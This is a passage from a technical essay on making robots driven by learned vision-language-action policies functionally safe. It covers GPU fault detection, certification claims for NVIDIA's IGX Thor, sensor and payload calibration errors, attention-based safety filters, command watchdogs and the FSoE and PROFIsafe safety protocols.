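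| In-system test | Permanent defects in logic and memory | At the next test | Faults that come and go between tests |
| Clock and voltage monitors | A wrong clock rate or supply voltage | Almost at once | Wrong arithmetic under normal conditions |
| Temperature monitor | Overheating | As soon as the sensor warms up, often seconds | A defect in a cool chip |
| GPU execution watchdog | A GPU program that hangs | When its time limit expires | A wrong result delivered on time |
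| Firewalls and memory management | Access to another program's memory | At the attempt | Bad data sent through a permitted channel |
| Heartbeat | A processor or program that has stopped | After a missing signal | A program that still sends the signal but computes nonsense |

The "when" column describes how such mechanisms generally work. NVIDIA's public brief gives no detection times.

In-system tests can leave faults undetected the longest. They feed test patterns through the chip's logic and memory, which overwrites the circuits' current state, so they normally run at start-up or shutdown. They are mainly meant to find latent faults, such as a broken voltage monitor that nobody notices while the voltage is normal. A fault that appears at a random time between two tests stays undetected for half the interval on average, which is 12 hours for a robot that restarts daily and about two weeks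 for one that restarts monthly.

The GPU watchdog's time limit has to allow for the slowest legitimate computation. For a policy that normally takes 111 milliseconds, like SmolVLA on the UR10e, a designer might set the limit at 200 milliseconds. If the GPU hangs at the start of an inference, a tool moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 5 centimetres before the watchdog detects the hang.

Error reporting can also fail. The Orin manual warns that the error queue for two types of storage interface holds only one entry, so the software may drop a critical error that arrives while it is reporting a minor one. NVIDIA suggests treating every error from these interfaces as critical, which causes some unnecessary stops.

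Halos Core offers a configuration with a hypervisor to prevent faults in one program from spreading to another. The policy runs under Linux in one virtual machine, and safety-critical functions run in another under QNX, a real-time operating system. The GPU can also be split into isolated instances with guaranteed performance, so a network that detects people does not have to wait for the policy. The partitions still share a chip and its package, so the common-cause risks already described remain.

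A wrong multiplication is harder to catch than a flipped memory bit. In a technical article on Halos, NVIDIA proposes having two different engines, such as the GPU and the processor cores, calculate the same result so that a comparison reveals a fault in either. This works for a small safety program, but processor cores would take far too long to repeat every inference of a large policy.

### What carries over from cars

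NVIDIA developed much of this for self-driving cars and presents more than 18,000 engineering years of automotive work as the foundation of Halos for Robotics. According to its technical article, the two fields share development processes and tools. That is reasonable, because a flipped bit is the same fault in a car and in a robot. The analysis of how each circuit can fail also remains useful if temperature, supply voltage and other operating conditions are comparable.

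The assumed use doesn't carry over from cars to robots. An ASIL depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation occurs, and whether the driver or somebody else could still avoid the harm. A worker whose hand is between a gripper and a table can't avoid harm by steering away, as a driver might. The level a car function needs therefore doesn't show what level a robot function needs, and the two standards contain no official conversion between ASIL and SIL.

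Operating hours also differ. A car driven for an hour a day operates for 365 hours a year and usually has a start-up test before each journey. A robot on three shifts can operate for 8,760 hours a year with only a few restarts. The designer has to check whether the test interval in the chip's failure analysis still applies, and may have to schedule restarts to meet it.

Chip makers cannot know every detail of the final system in advance. Under ISO 26262, they can develop a "safety element out of context", a part built for an assumed use, and list their assumptions in a safety manual. The vehicle manufacturer then checks whether the assumptions hold. IEC 61508 likewise relies on a safety manual for parts from outside suppliers. For a robot, the integrator must also define the safe state, show that the system has the architecture ISO 13849 requires, and connect certified sensors and drives,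 because a stop signal from IGX Thor provides no protection if the drive can fail to act on it.

### Capable, compatible, inspected and certified

NVIDIA's publications use several words for the platform's status, and they differ in strength.

- "Targets" describes a design goal. NVIDIA's article on the IGX Thor family uses it for SIL 2, although the same sentence states that the computer complies with IEC 61508.
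- "Capable" means that a part can serve in a safety function up to the stated level, provided that the integrator follows the safety manual and the rest of the function is good enough. NVIDIA calls the safety island "SIL 3 capable".
- "Compatible" has no fixed meaning in IEC 61508. In the product brief, NVIDIA uses "compliant" for the car standard and "compatible" for IEC 61508 in the same sentence, which suggests that it checked the process against the former and mapped the result to the latter.
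- "Inspected" means that someone examined an item against stated requirements and reported the findings.
- "Certified" means that a certification body has decided that a defined version meets a standard, normally under conditions listed with the certificate.

On 22 June, NVIDIA said that TÜV SÜD had inspected the Thor chip and Halos Core for ISO 26262. It said another German testing company, TÜV Rheinland, "is inspecting" IGX Thor, the Halos software and a sensor interface for certification readiness under functional safety standards, so the inspection for robots was still under way when the product launched.

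Other texts from the same day make stronger claims. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) calls TÜV SÜD's inspection of Halos Core a "certification", and NVIDIA's own technical article describes Halos Core as certified to automotive standards. The product brief lists a TÜV Rheinland inspection report among the documents for customers, as did NVIDIA's February version. TÜV Rheinland had apparently completed some inspection by then, but the brief doesn't state which parts the inspection covered.

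The wording was still inconsistent in November, when NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* described the hardware as "safety certifiable" in one place and as certified in another. It refers readers to third-party documents for the exact configuration and scope. None of these publications names an IEC 61508 certificate for IGX Thor. Designers should therefore ask for the certificate, including its version numbers and conditions, and plan without one until they receive it. NVIDIA still offered Halos Core for IGX only as early access in June, so the version in a finished robot may differ from the one the testers examined.

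### An inspection lab run by the chip's maker

NVIDIA also inspects its customers' products through its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. At a robot maker's request, the lab checks that the maker has integrated the platform correctly and issues a report and an inspection certificate. The robot maker takes these to an outside certification body, such as TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD or UL Solutions, which decides on the final certificate.

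One concern is that NVIDIA earns money when robots built on its chips reach the market. Liang (2026) puts this commercial motive in the headline, *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway*. However, the maker of a complex chip is well placed to notice that a customer has left an error signal unconnected.

The *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) from ANAB, an American accreditation board, lists the lab as a "Type C (second party)" body. For robots and other machinery, the lab is accredited to review documents against NVIDIA's own application note, which NVIDIA based on IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. The accredited method includes no physical test of the robot. NVIDIA releases the note only under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't judge whether its requirements are strict enough.

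In June, ANAB (2026) described the accreditation as independent verification of the programme's competence, consistency and impartiality. This verification covers how the lab works and does not make the lab independent of NVIDIA. According to PJLA's accreditation checklist *LF 56 Inspection*, a Type C body may belong to an organisation that designs or supplies the items it inspects.

NVIDIA's lab is accredited under the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, and its certificate expires on 2 January 2027. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), the 2026 edition replaces the old types of inspection body with "Type A" and "non-A". A Type A body must not be part of a company that designs, makes or supplies the items it inspects or competing ones. A non-A body must separate inspection from its other work, and the same person normally may not both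 design and inspect an item. The lab would presumably be non-A.

The outside certifier therefore addresses the concern better, but its value depends on how much it checks for itself. NVIDIA promotes the lab partly by saying that robot makers need not have the platform re-evaluated from scratch, and this does save months of duplicate work. But if NVIDIA's application note assumed a daily restart and the robot restarted once a month, a certifier who accepted the lab's report without checking that assumption would miss the problem. The same oversight could recur in every product that went through the lab.

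### Platforms with separate motion control

The Taiwanese manufacturer NEXCOM combines IGX Thor with its own safety hardware. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that NEXCOM's motion modules are certified to SIL 2 and to PL d, Category 3. This certification bears more directly on worker safety because it covers the part of the robot that controls motion. The GPU computer can fail without disabling the certified stop, as long as the modules don't depend on that computer for power or for their limits. Texas Instruments follows the same principle in its design, which places two safety controllers next to an application processor.

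NVIDIA's *Safety MCU* describes a similar arrangement for IGX Orin, the predecessor of IGX Thor. In its example factory, a robot arm has its own safety device for emergency and protective stops. The IGX computer monitors the area through cameras and requests a stop when it predicts a safety violation. If the IGX computer's GPU fails, the arm loses this early warning but keeps its own stops. A conveyor belt in the same factory relies on IGX for its protective functions, so its safety depends much more on the computer's safety claims being correct.

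### Injected faults

An undetected GPU fault can cause silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but produces a wrong result. Researchers study this by injecting faults at levels ranging from single logic gates to a robot's finished commands.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU running small test programs. The simulation took more than three million simulator hours. The wrong results included infinities, values replaced by zero, "not a number" codes and flipped bits. Only a minority of the results with flipped bits had a single flipped bit. Many simpler experiments flip one bit at a time, so the networks they test may look more robust than they are.

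The effect of a bit flip depends on which bit changes. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks, 0.5 becomes about 0.504 if the lowest bit flips, 0.75 if the highest fraction bit flips, and 1.7 × 10³⁸ if the highest exponent bit flips. Software can easily reject a command containing the huge value, but a speed of 0.75 metres per second instead of 0.5 looks normal.

Errors inside a network can also spread. In *CREATE* (2026), researchers injected bit flips at varying error rates into the planner and controller networks of simulated embodied AI systems. They corrupted the outputs of each network's matrix multiplications, which had 8-bit integer inputs. The errors strongly skewed the planner's normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer, while the controller's normalisation stayed comparatively stable.

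A small calculation shows how one error can do this. Take a layer of 1,000 values, all of size 1, and a normalisation that divides each by the root mean square, which is also 1. If a fault turns one value into 1,000, the root mean square rises to

√((999 × 1² + 1,000²) / 1,000) ≈ 31.6

The other 999 values shrink to about 0.03, so a single wrong number almost erases the rest of the layer, including whatever the network had extracted from the camera image.

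*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) injects faults into language models at the level of GPU instructions, which is between the gate level of the first study and the network-output level of *CREATE*. *Alpha* (2026) injects faults at a higher level, in a simulated robot arm controlled by a language model. Its software delays sensor data, makes the grip slip, sets positions the arm can't reach and corrupts the planner's output, singly or in combination. Such tests show how the rest of a robot responds to bad output, but not how often a GPU would produce it.

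None of these studies traces a fault from a GPU's gates to the movement of a real arm, so an engineer has no sound basis for claiming that, say, only one GPU fault in a thousand leads to a dangerous command. It is safer to assume that any undetected fault can produce any command the interface accepts. Engineers already need to make the same assumption about the policy itself.

### A bad policy on a fault-free GPU

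Suppose a policy has learned to grasp a white cup, and someone in a white glove reaches for the same spot. The network misidentifies the glove as the cup. The memory returns every parameter correctly, the GPU multiplies without error, and the result arrives on time. The safety island receives its heartbeat and detects no fault, even though the gripper is moving towards the person's hand.

The mistake is in the trained parameters, which the hardware applies exactly, so a second GPU would only repeat it.

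Dangerous policy mistakes are also far more frequent than dangerous hardware failures. If a policy makes a dangerous mistake in one of every hundred tasks and performs one task a minute, it makes 0.6 such mistakes an hour. Hardware at the weak end of SIL 2 fails dangerously once in a million hours, or 600,000 times less often, so eliminating GPU hardware failures would barely change the combined rate.

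The platform's safety claims are most useful for programs on the chip other than the learned policy. They can support a monitor in the safety island, or the hardware side of a function that detects people. For such a function, the designer must separately show that the detection network is reliable, because the chip's SIL covers hardware faults such as flipped bits but does not cover the network's failure to detect a worker.

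## Sensors and settings that both controllers rely on

Two computers with separate power supplies, clocks and software can still make the same mistake if they read the same faulty sensor. Giving each computer its own sensor doesn't help if someone has entered the same wrong tool weight in both computers. The third premise, that the certified controller measures correctly, therefore depends on both the sensors and the settings used to convert their signals into positions, speeds and forces.

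| Sensor | Who uses it | How it fails | What detects the fault | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position sensor | Policy, motion controller, certified controller | The signal freezes, or a counter misses a turn of the motor | A second sensor, or a comparison with the commanded position | A wrong zero position |
| Joint torque sensor or motor current | Certified controller, motion controller, some policies | The reading drifts, or friction distorts it | A second channel, or a comparison with the torque a model predicts | A wrong payload setting |
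| Camera | Policy, safety filter | Glare, dirt, a frozen image or a knocked mount | A second camera, or a marker in a known place | An object outside both cameras' view |
| Safety laser scanner | Certified controller, sometimes the policy's map of the room | A dirty window or a shifted housing | Built-in tests of the window and of a known background | Anything above or below the scanning plane |

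### Joint positions

The robot manufacturer ABB checks joint positions without a second sensor on each joint. According to ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the main computer sends every commanded motor position to both the drives and the safety controller. The safety controller compares the commanded position with the one measured by the motor's sensor. If the sensor's signal freezes during a movement, the difference between the two positions soon exceeds the permitted lag and the arm stops.

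The sensor also has its own check. It outputs the sine and cosine of the motor's angle as separate signals, and their squares must add up to 1. If the cosine signal loses a fifth of its strength, the sum at 45 degrees falls to 0.5 + 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.82. At 90 degrees the cosine is zero and the sum is still 1, so the check can't detect the fault until the motor turns away from that angle.

These checks detect faults in the sensor and the drive. If a policy commands an unsafe movement and the arm follows it exactly, the commanded and measured positions agree, so the checks pass and only the limits can stop the arm.

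The comparison also can't detect a wrong zero position, because both values count from the same zero. ABB's remedy is to move the arm to a stored position, where someone must check by eye that every joint is in place. ABB warns that skipping this check can jeopardise safety. The arm can instead touch a switch at a known place, but the controller then accepts any position within half a motor turn. On a joint with 100:1 gearing, that is 1.8 degrees, so a safety plane could be wrong by 4 centimetres at the end of a 1.3-metre arm.

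Pushing against a workpiece makes the arm lag behind its commands, so users can raise the limit on permitted lag in areas where the robot has to push. ABB does not allow people in those areas. A learned policy that inserts plugs or wipes tables might need the wider limit over most of its workspace.

### Two kilograms missing from the payload setting

Force is harder to measure than position. Most certified controllers measure joint torques or motor currents, subtract what a model predicts for the arm, tool and load, and attribute the remainder to contact. If someone enters the wrong weight for the tool or load, the estimated contact force will also be wrong.

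Suppose the gripper holds a 2-kilogram object but the payload setting is zero. The policy carries the object normally, because it works from camera images and the motion controller corrects any sagging. The gripper then presses down on a hand lying on the table. The hand pushes up while the unmodelled weight pulls down, so the two partly cancel in the certified controller's calculation:

calculated force = true force − Δm(g + a)

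Here Δm is the missing mass, g is 9.81 metres per second squared, and a is the gripper's upward acceleration. With the limit set at 140 newtons, the standard's value for a clamped hand, the arm stops too late:

| Movement of the gripper | Error | True force when the controller calculates 140 N |
|---|---|---|
| At rest or at constant speed | 19.6 N | 159.6 N |
| Moving down and braking at 5 m/s² | 29.6 N | 169.6 N |
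| Moving down and speeding up at 5 m/s² | 9.6 N | 149.6 N |

An arm that brakes on the way down accelerates upward, so the error is largest when the arm slows above the table, where a hand is likely to be. If the gripper traps a hand against a shelf above it, the error has the opposite effect and, with the arm at rest, the stop triggers at about 120 newtons.

Harmless errors, which signal excessive force when there is none, are easy to notice because they stop production, but an error that hides a real force gives no such warning. In *38234*, a forum thread named after one of ABB's error codes, a robot reported excessive force while moving through free air. One reply attributed the error to the inertia of the tool or load during acceleration and suggested accelerating more gently.

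Some controllers check for a steady force that the payload setting doesn't explain. FANUC's *Operator's Manual (Collaborative Robot Function)* (2015) shows a screen with a force limit of 150 newtons and a payload error margin of 60 newtons. The robot stops if the unexplained load exceeds the margin, but 60 newtons is the weight of 6.1 kilograms, so the 2-kilogram mistake would not stop the robot.

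An ordinary robot program can also set the payload. Universal Robots' *C283 Safety system* lists an error for a payload outside the allowed range and advises looking for a script command that set it. A payload setting of zero is within that range even when the arm is holding 2 kilograms. If the software around a learned policy estimates each object's weight from the camera image and sets the payload to that estimate, the network's errors enter a certified force calculation.

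Incorrect tool dimensions can cause a similar error in speed. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, the speed limit applies at the elbow, the flange and user-defined tool positions. If the tip of a tool is 30 centimetres from the wrist's axis of rotation but the setting puts it at 10, then when the wrist turns at 2 radians per second, the controller calculates a tip speed of 0.2 metres per second instead of 0.6. The policy can still do its task well, especially if it learned from demonstrations with this tool.

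### Checking the payload

ABB's force limit takes only the tool's weight into account by default, so the user has to leave a margin for the load. For one of its arms, the CRB 15000, ABB offers a function that checks the load:

1. The robot enters a zone where it may change its load.
2. The program selects one of up to eight payloads that an engineer has stored.
3. The arm moves straight up at a constant speed, so that acceleration does not distort the measurement.
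4. The safety controller compares the measured joint torques with those predicted for each stored payload, and accepts the selection if it matches closely enough.

This suits a machine that handles the same few parts. A policy that picks up whatever it finds will soon encounter more than the eight loads on the list, and ABB warns that a load missing from the list leads to undefined results. The function also can't detect that the gripper has dropped its load outside the zone, and someone leaning on the arm can spoil the test. A policy is unlikely to produce the exact vertical movement, so an ordinary program would have to take over after each grasp.

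FANUC requires a person to confirm the payload after every start, and warns that if the confirmed payload is wrong, the robot's estimate of external force will be wrong too. For parts of unknown weight, FANUC America describes a newer function in which the robot measures the load with its own force sensor and updates the setting. Nobody has to guess the weight, but the same sensor now both weighs the load and detects contact. If the sensor reads 10 per cent low, the load seems too light, and a later contact force of 156 newtons reads as 140. Comparing the two readings would not reveal the error, because both are low by the same proportion.

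An external force gauge does not depend on these settings. An engineer can press the arm onto one with the heaviest load in the gripper, at several places and speeds, and compare the readings with the limit. The contact point also matters because ABB's calculation assumes that the whole force acts at one point on the tool. The true force can be much greater if a large tool traps someone elsewhere. On FANUC's CRX arms, a contact close to a joint's axis may not stop the robot even when the force exceeds the limit, because the force has little leverage there. A force of 200 newtons at 10 centimetres from the axis produces the same torque as 25 newtons at 80 centimetres.

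### Raw signals, processed values and calibration

If two computers share a raw signal, such as the sine and cosine signals from a motor's position sensor, each calculates the joint's position with its own program. Both depend on the same sensor and cable, but a bug in one program doesn't affect the other.

If both controllers use the same processed value, they also depend on the same program that produced it. For example, a smoothing filter that averages force over 100 milliseconds hides a short blow from every controller that uses its output. Robots from the Taiwanese manufacturer Techman Robot display a "TCP Force" estimated from a model, but the company's *Safety Manual* warns that the protective function uses a different value. A policy that relies on the displayed force may therefore press harder than the protective function allows and cause a stop, which is a nuisance but not dangerous.

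Calibration is the easiest of the three to overlook, because two controllers can share it without sharing any hardware. Even with two perfect force sensors, both computers will calculate the same wrong force if they subtract the same wrong payload. Comparing settings in software doesn't help much. Universal Robots' safety system reports an error if its configuration checksum differs from the one in the operator's software, but it doesn't detect a wrong tool length that appears in both copies. KUKA (2016) includes each safety-rated tool's geometry and load data in its checklists for accepting a robot, which at least makes someone responsible for the values.

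### Letting the policy read without writing

A policy often needs joint positions and forces that the certified controller already measures. The certified controller can own the sensor and send a copy of each reading to the policy's computer over an optical link. If the link has a light source at the controller's end and only a detector at the computer's end, the policy's computer has no physical means of sending anything back. The certified controller must transmit on a fixed schedule without waiting for a reply, or a crash of the policy's computer could delay it. An ordinary network cable with software that only sends in one direction gives weaker protection, because an attacker can change the software.

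For an analogue sensor, an isolating amplifier can copy the signal across an electrical gap, so a surge or short circuit on the policy's side does not reach the original line.

Cameras need more care because they usually accept commands from the computer that reads them. If the policy's software shortens the exposure to reduce blur, the image may become too dark for another program to detect a person. The protective side should control the camera's settings and pass the images to the policy.

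On ABB's controller, the commanded and measured motor positions both reach the safety controller through the main computer. ABB handles the two values in separate processes, and the Swedish research institute RISE has assessed the safety functions. Anyone adding a learned policy should run it on another machine that only sends setpoints to the main computer, so that the policy's software cannot interfere with either value.

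### One camera for the policy and its filter

Camera-based safety filters usually use the same camera view as the policy. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), one external depth camera supplied both the policy and the filter on a small SO-101 arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it.

Agarwal also measured in simulation how protection depends on locating the hazard accurately. Shifting the filter's model of the hazard by 2.5 centimetres preserved 92 per cent of the reduction in collisions, and shifting it by 5 centimetres preserved 73 per cent. Knocking a camera by three degrees causes an error of about 5 centimetres at a distance of one metre. In 6 of 624 simulated episodes, a vision-language model gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name and the filter guarded another object. The overall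 collision rate was the same as with the correct name, so it did not reveal this fault.

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) takes this dependence further by reading attention weights from inside the policy. These weights determine how much each part of an image contributes to the network's next calculation. A VLA has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and the team found one head in π0.5 that reliably concentrates on the object the robot is about to approach.

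A separate network finds the movable objects at the start. The software fits an ellipsoid around each one and tracks its centre. The filter exempts the object that receives the most attention relative to its size, because the robot has to touch it, and treats the others as obstacles. If no object clearly ranks first, the filter exempts none. A control barrier function then corrects the gripper's movement. If no permitted movement exists, the software commands the arm to stand still.

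The team compared this with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start but never updated it. The figures below are averages over four groups of SafeLIBERO tasks.

| Set-up | Collisions, obstacle still | Completed without collision, obstacle still | Collisions, obstacle moving | Completed without collision, obstacle moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 82.3% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
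| Obstacle position fixed at the start | 20.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
| Attention filter | 27.4% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

Reading the attention took 0.8 milliseconds, but the whole filter took 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, on a workstation with two large GPUs. The moving obstacles were deliberately kept slower than the arm, and the filter protects only the gripper.

Although the filter in this design depends on the policy, an object that the policy overlooks is still safe from the gripper, provided the separate network has found it. Such an object receives little attention from the policy, so the filter keeps treating it as an obstacle.

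The dangerous case is a policy that misidentifies a hand as its target, as in the earlier example of the white glove and the cup. When the policy's attention settles on the glove, the policy commands the gripper to close on the hand, and the filter doesn't block the command because the same error has caused it to exempt the glove.

Park and colleagues recorded the policy's attention in 80 episodes, of which it failed 36. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had more concentrated early attention on the correct object 89 per cent of the time. They present this as a useful warning signal, but it makes using attention to choose the exemption more worrying, because attention is least reliable when the policy is failing, which is when the filter matters most.

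A person can also be missing from the obstacle list. The team trained the separate network to find objects a robot can handle. The software fits ellipsoids only at the start of an episode, so a hand that reaches in later would not have one. A designer could add a detector for people that overrules any exemption, but it would need its own camera and its own evidence of reliability.

### When to share a sensor

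Sharing sensors saves money and weight, since a second torque sensor in every joint adds mass and reduces the arm's payload. It also keeps the data consistent. If two computers read separate sensors 10 milliseconds apart, their positions for a tool moving at 1 metre per second differ by a centimetre, and a strict comparison would stop the arm unnecessarily. A policy that receives the certified controller's readings can also learn to slow down before it reaches a limit.

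These advantages are convincing for joint positions because physics provides a good independent check, the certified controller can own the sensor, and a detected fault can stop the arm. Separate torque sensors add little if both controllers use the same payload setting, so the money is better spent on verifying the load.

The case for separate sensors is much stronger for detecting people. The controller has no commanded value to check a camera's view of a person against, and conditions that cause errors in the policy, such as glare or an unfamiliar glove, can cause errors in any other network that uses the same image. A safety-rated scanner works on a different principle and doesn't need to recognise what it detects. It has to be mounted where the robot and its load cannot block its view, because a large box in the gripper can hide a person from both the scanner and the camera.

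## Watchdogs and plausibility checks on the policy's commands

A learned policy's commands reach the robot over an ordinary data connection. Software between the policy and the robot queues future actions and turns them into setpoints. *Asynchronous Robot Inference*, a guide from the AI software company Hugging Face, describes a design in which the robot's program sends new camera images to the policy when the queue falls below a chosen length.

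Software can test each setpoint before it reaches the motors. Such tests can detect a broken computer or connection before the arm crosses a certified limit.

| Failure | How it can happen | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The sending program crashes | Timeout |
| Delay | A busy network holds messages back | Time stamp and age limit |
| Repetition | A network switch sends a stored message again | Sequence counter |
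| Reordering | Two messages take different routes | Sequence counter |
| Corruption | Electrical interference flips a bit | Checksum |
| Invalid number | A calculation in the network divides zero by zero | Explicit test for invalid numbers |
| Sudden jump | A new action chunk starts somewhere else | Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk |
| Old image | The GPU hangs while the queue keeps playing | Limit on the age of the image |

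A proposed extension to LeRobot, Hugging Face's robot-learning library, is meant to tolerate lost, duplicated and reordered messages between the policy's computer and the robot.

### From heartbeat to chunk comparison

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends regularly to show that it is still running. A watchdog restarts a timer at each heartbeat and triggers a reaction if the timer runs out. The stream of setpoints can serve as the heartbeat. According to Franka Robotics, its controller bridges short gaps by assuming constant acceleration or torque, and stops the motion after 20 missed cycles, or 20 milliseconds. A tool that moves at 1 metre per second and accelerates at the interface's limit of 9 metres per second squared covers 2.2 centimetres in that time.

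A timeout does not detect repeated or out-of-order messages. The sender therefore numbers its messages, and the receiver discards any whose number is not higher than that of the last one it accepted.

Numbering messages does not reveal delay. Suppose messages leave every 20 milliseconds and each takes 1 millisecond longer to arrive than the one before. They arrive in order, 21 milliseconds apart, but after ten seconds the newest is almost half a second old. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the standard for safety messages on industrial networks, gives slowly increasing delay as an example. A time stamp in each message lets the receiver detect the delay, as long as the two computers' clocks agree.

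A checksum detects changed bits. The sender calculates a short number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. With a 32-bit checksum, a random message has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing.

An intact message can still contain an invalid value, such as "not a number" (NaN) in place of a joint position. In standard computer arithmetic, NaN is neither greater nor smaller than any number. A range check that rejects positions above the maximum or below the minimum therefore lets NaN through, so the program has to test for it separately.

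Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk detect jumps within the permitted range. Franka's controller calculates all three from successive setpoints. If q is the commanded joint position and Δt the cycle time, then

v = (q − previous q) / Δt, a = (v − previous v) / Δt, j = (a − previous a) / Δt

One lost message can make an ordinary command look violent. The acceleration limit for each joint of the Franka Research 3 is 10 radians per second squared. Suppose a joint is turning at a steady 1 radian per second when one message is lost. Without bridging, the next setpoint would be 0.002 radians away instead of 0.001. The calculated speed would double to 2 radians per second, which is still allowed, but the calculated acceleration would be 1,000 radians per second squared, a hundred times the limit.

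Franka's client software also has a rate limiter, on by default, which adjusts commands to keep them within the robot's limits. This helps when messages are lost, but it can hide a serious fault. If the policy's output jumps by half a radian, a controller that rejects jumps stops the arm, but a rate limiter turns the jump into a fast, smooth movement to the wrong place. Franka recommends switching the limiter off for the first tests of a new control program.

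Comparing commanded with measured motion can reveal a stuck joint or a collision. ABB's safety controller makes this comparison, and Franka's controller will not start a motion whose first point is too far from the arm's actual position. In ros2_control, an open-source framework for robot control, the permitted deviation from a planned path defaults to zero, which turns the check off.

Software can also compare successive action chunks. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, uses chunks of 50 actions that cover one second, and its policies can compute the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. Where two chunks overlap in time, they should roughly agree. If one steers the robot to the left of a vase and the next steers it to the right, averaging them may send the robot into the vase. Disagreement is a reason for caution but doesn't prove a fault, because a good policy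 also changes its plan when someone moves the cup the robot is reaching for.

### One control cycle

The pseudocode below applies most of these checks to a robot that receives 50 setpoints per second. "Out" stands for the position, speed and acceleration last sent to the motors.

```
every 20 ms:
    m = message received in this cycle, or none

    if m exists and (its checksum is wrong
                     or m.counter <= last_counter
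                     or now - m.send_time >= 40 ms):
        m = none                        # treat it as lost

    if m is none:
        if now - last_good >= 60 ms:              stop
        otherwise continue at the same speed and update out
        end the cycle

    last_good = now
    last_counter = m.counter

    if now - m.image_time >= 700 ms:              stop
    if any number in m is NaN or infinite:        stop
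    if m.position is outside the joint range:     stop

    v = (m.position - out.position) / 0.02
    a = (v - out.v) / 0.02
    j = (a - out.a) / 0.02
    if the size of v, a or j exceeds its limit:   stop
    if out.position is too far from the measured position:  stop

    send m.position to the motors
    out = (m.position, v, a)
```

The program treats a corrupted, repeated or late message as a lost one, so a long run of bad messages triggers the same timeout as no messages at all. It does not compare chunks, because that check belongs in the program that manages the queue, which receives a new chunk only once per inference.

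Each message carries two timestamps, one for when it left the computer and one for when the camera took the image behind the command. If the GPU hangs, the computer may keep sending commands based on an old image, and the gap between the two timestamps will grow.

### A GPU that hangs with half a second of commands queued

Suppose a policy produces chunks of 50 actions, which the robot executes at 50 per second. Inference normally takes 0.1 seconds. The queue program runs on an ordinary processor core and requests a new chunk when 25 actions, or half a second of motion, remain.

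| Time since the image | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The camera takes an image |
| 0.10 s | The chunk arrives; the program drops the first five actions, whose time has passed, and queues the other 45 |
| 0.50 s | With 25 actions left, the program sends a new image, and the GPU hangs |
| 0.60 s | The next chunk should arrive but does not |
| 0.70 s | The image behind the current command reaches the age limit |
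| 1.00 s | The queue is empty |
| 1.04 s | The watchdog on the command stream runs out |

For half a second after the hang, the queue program sends a setpoint every 20 milliseconds, each with a new number, a current sending time and a correct checksum. The watchdog on the stream detects no fault, because the messages arrive as they should. It times out 60 milliseconds after the last message.

The age limit stops the arm 0.34 seconds earlier than the watchdog alone would. At 0.5 metres per second, the tool therefore travels 10 centimetres between the hang and the stop command instead of 27. Braking adds to both distances. There is little room to lower the limit, because images are up to 0.6 seconds old in normal operation. Requesting chunks more often would allow a lower limit but would increase the load on the GPU.

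The delay can be even longer. ros2_control's *Details about parameters* explains that the framework counts its command timeout, which is off by default, from the last point of a trajectory. If the queue program had sent the whole chunk as one trajectory, a 0.2-second timeout would have expired at 1.2 seconds. If the program repeats the last position when the queue is empty, commands keep arriving and the watchdog never expires.

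A separate heartbeat from the policy's computer helps only if the program sends it after each completed inference, because a background task on the CPU can keep sending heartbeats long after the GPU has hung. The age limit can also miss stale images, because a faulty camera driver might deliver the same image repeatedly with new timestamps.

### Safety messages over an uncertified network

Stop signals and safe speed limits need stronger protection than ordinary setpoints, but they often travel through the same cables and switches. Engineers call such a network a black channel, which IEC defines as a communication system with at least one element not shown to meet IEC 61508. The certified devices at each end detect transmission errors, so the network between them needs no safety rating.

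Two common protocols for this are FSoE (FailSafe over EtherCAT) and PROFIsafe, which runs on PROFIBUS and PROFINET networks. Agility's humanoid Digit uses FSoE together with a PL d safety controller, according to The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025). EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019) describes the exchange:

1. The safety controller sends a frame with the safety data, a connection number and checksums, and starts a timer.
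2. The ordinary network carries the frame to a safety device, such as a drive.
3. The device checks the frame and replies with one of its own.
4. The controller sends the next frame only after it has received a valid reply.
5. If a timer runs out or a checksum is wrong, the connection resets and the outputs return to their safe state.

The timer covers the whole round trip, so delay can't slowly build up unnoticed as it can in a one-way stream. The connection number lets a device detect messages meant for another device.

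PROFIsafe uses similar measures, with an unusual sequence counter. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), both ends generate the 32-bit counter and include it in their checksum calculations instead of sending it in the messages. An old message therefore produces the wrong checksum even if every bit is intact. A counter that only alternated between 0 and 1 would be too short, because switches can store old messages and release them later.

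PROFIsafe adds less than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour to a safety function, under 1 per cent of what SIL 3 allows. FSoE stays below the same limit even when the network corrupts one bit in a hundred. At that error rate, only about 62 per cent of the shortest FSoE frames (48 bits) would arrive intact, so the robot would stop constantly, but it would almost never accept a corrupted message.

ICube Robotics' *fsoe tutorial* explains that a computer running ROS 2 driver software can relay FSoE frames between certified devices without being certified itself. A designer could in principle use the policy's computer for this. If that computer crashed, the frames would stop and the timers would halt the robot. This is safe, but it means every software crash would cause a protective stop.

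These protocols protect against accidental errors but not against attackers. The checksums use no secret key, so someone with access to the network and knowledge of the settings can calculate valid ones. IEC's standard leaves security to other standards.

### Why a perfectly transmitted command can be dangerous

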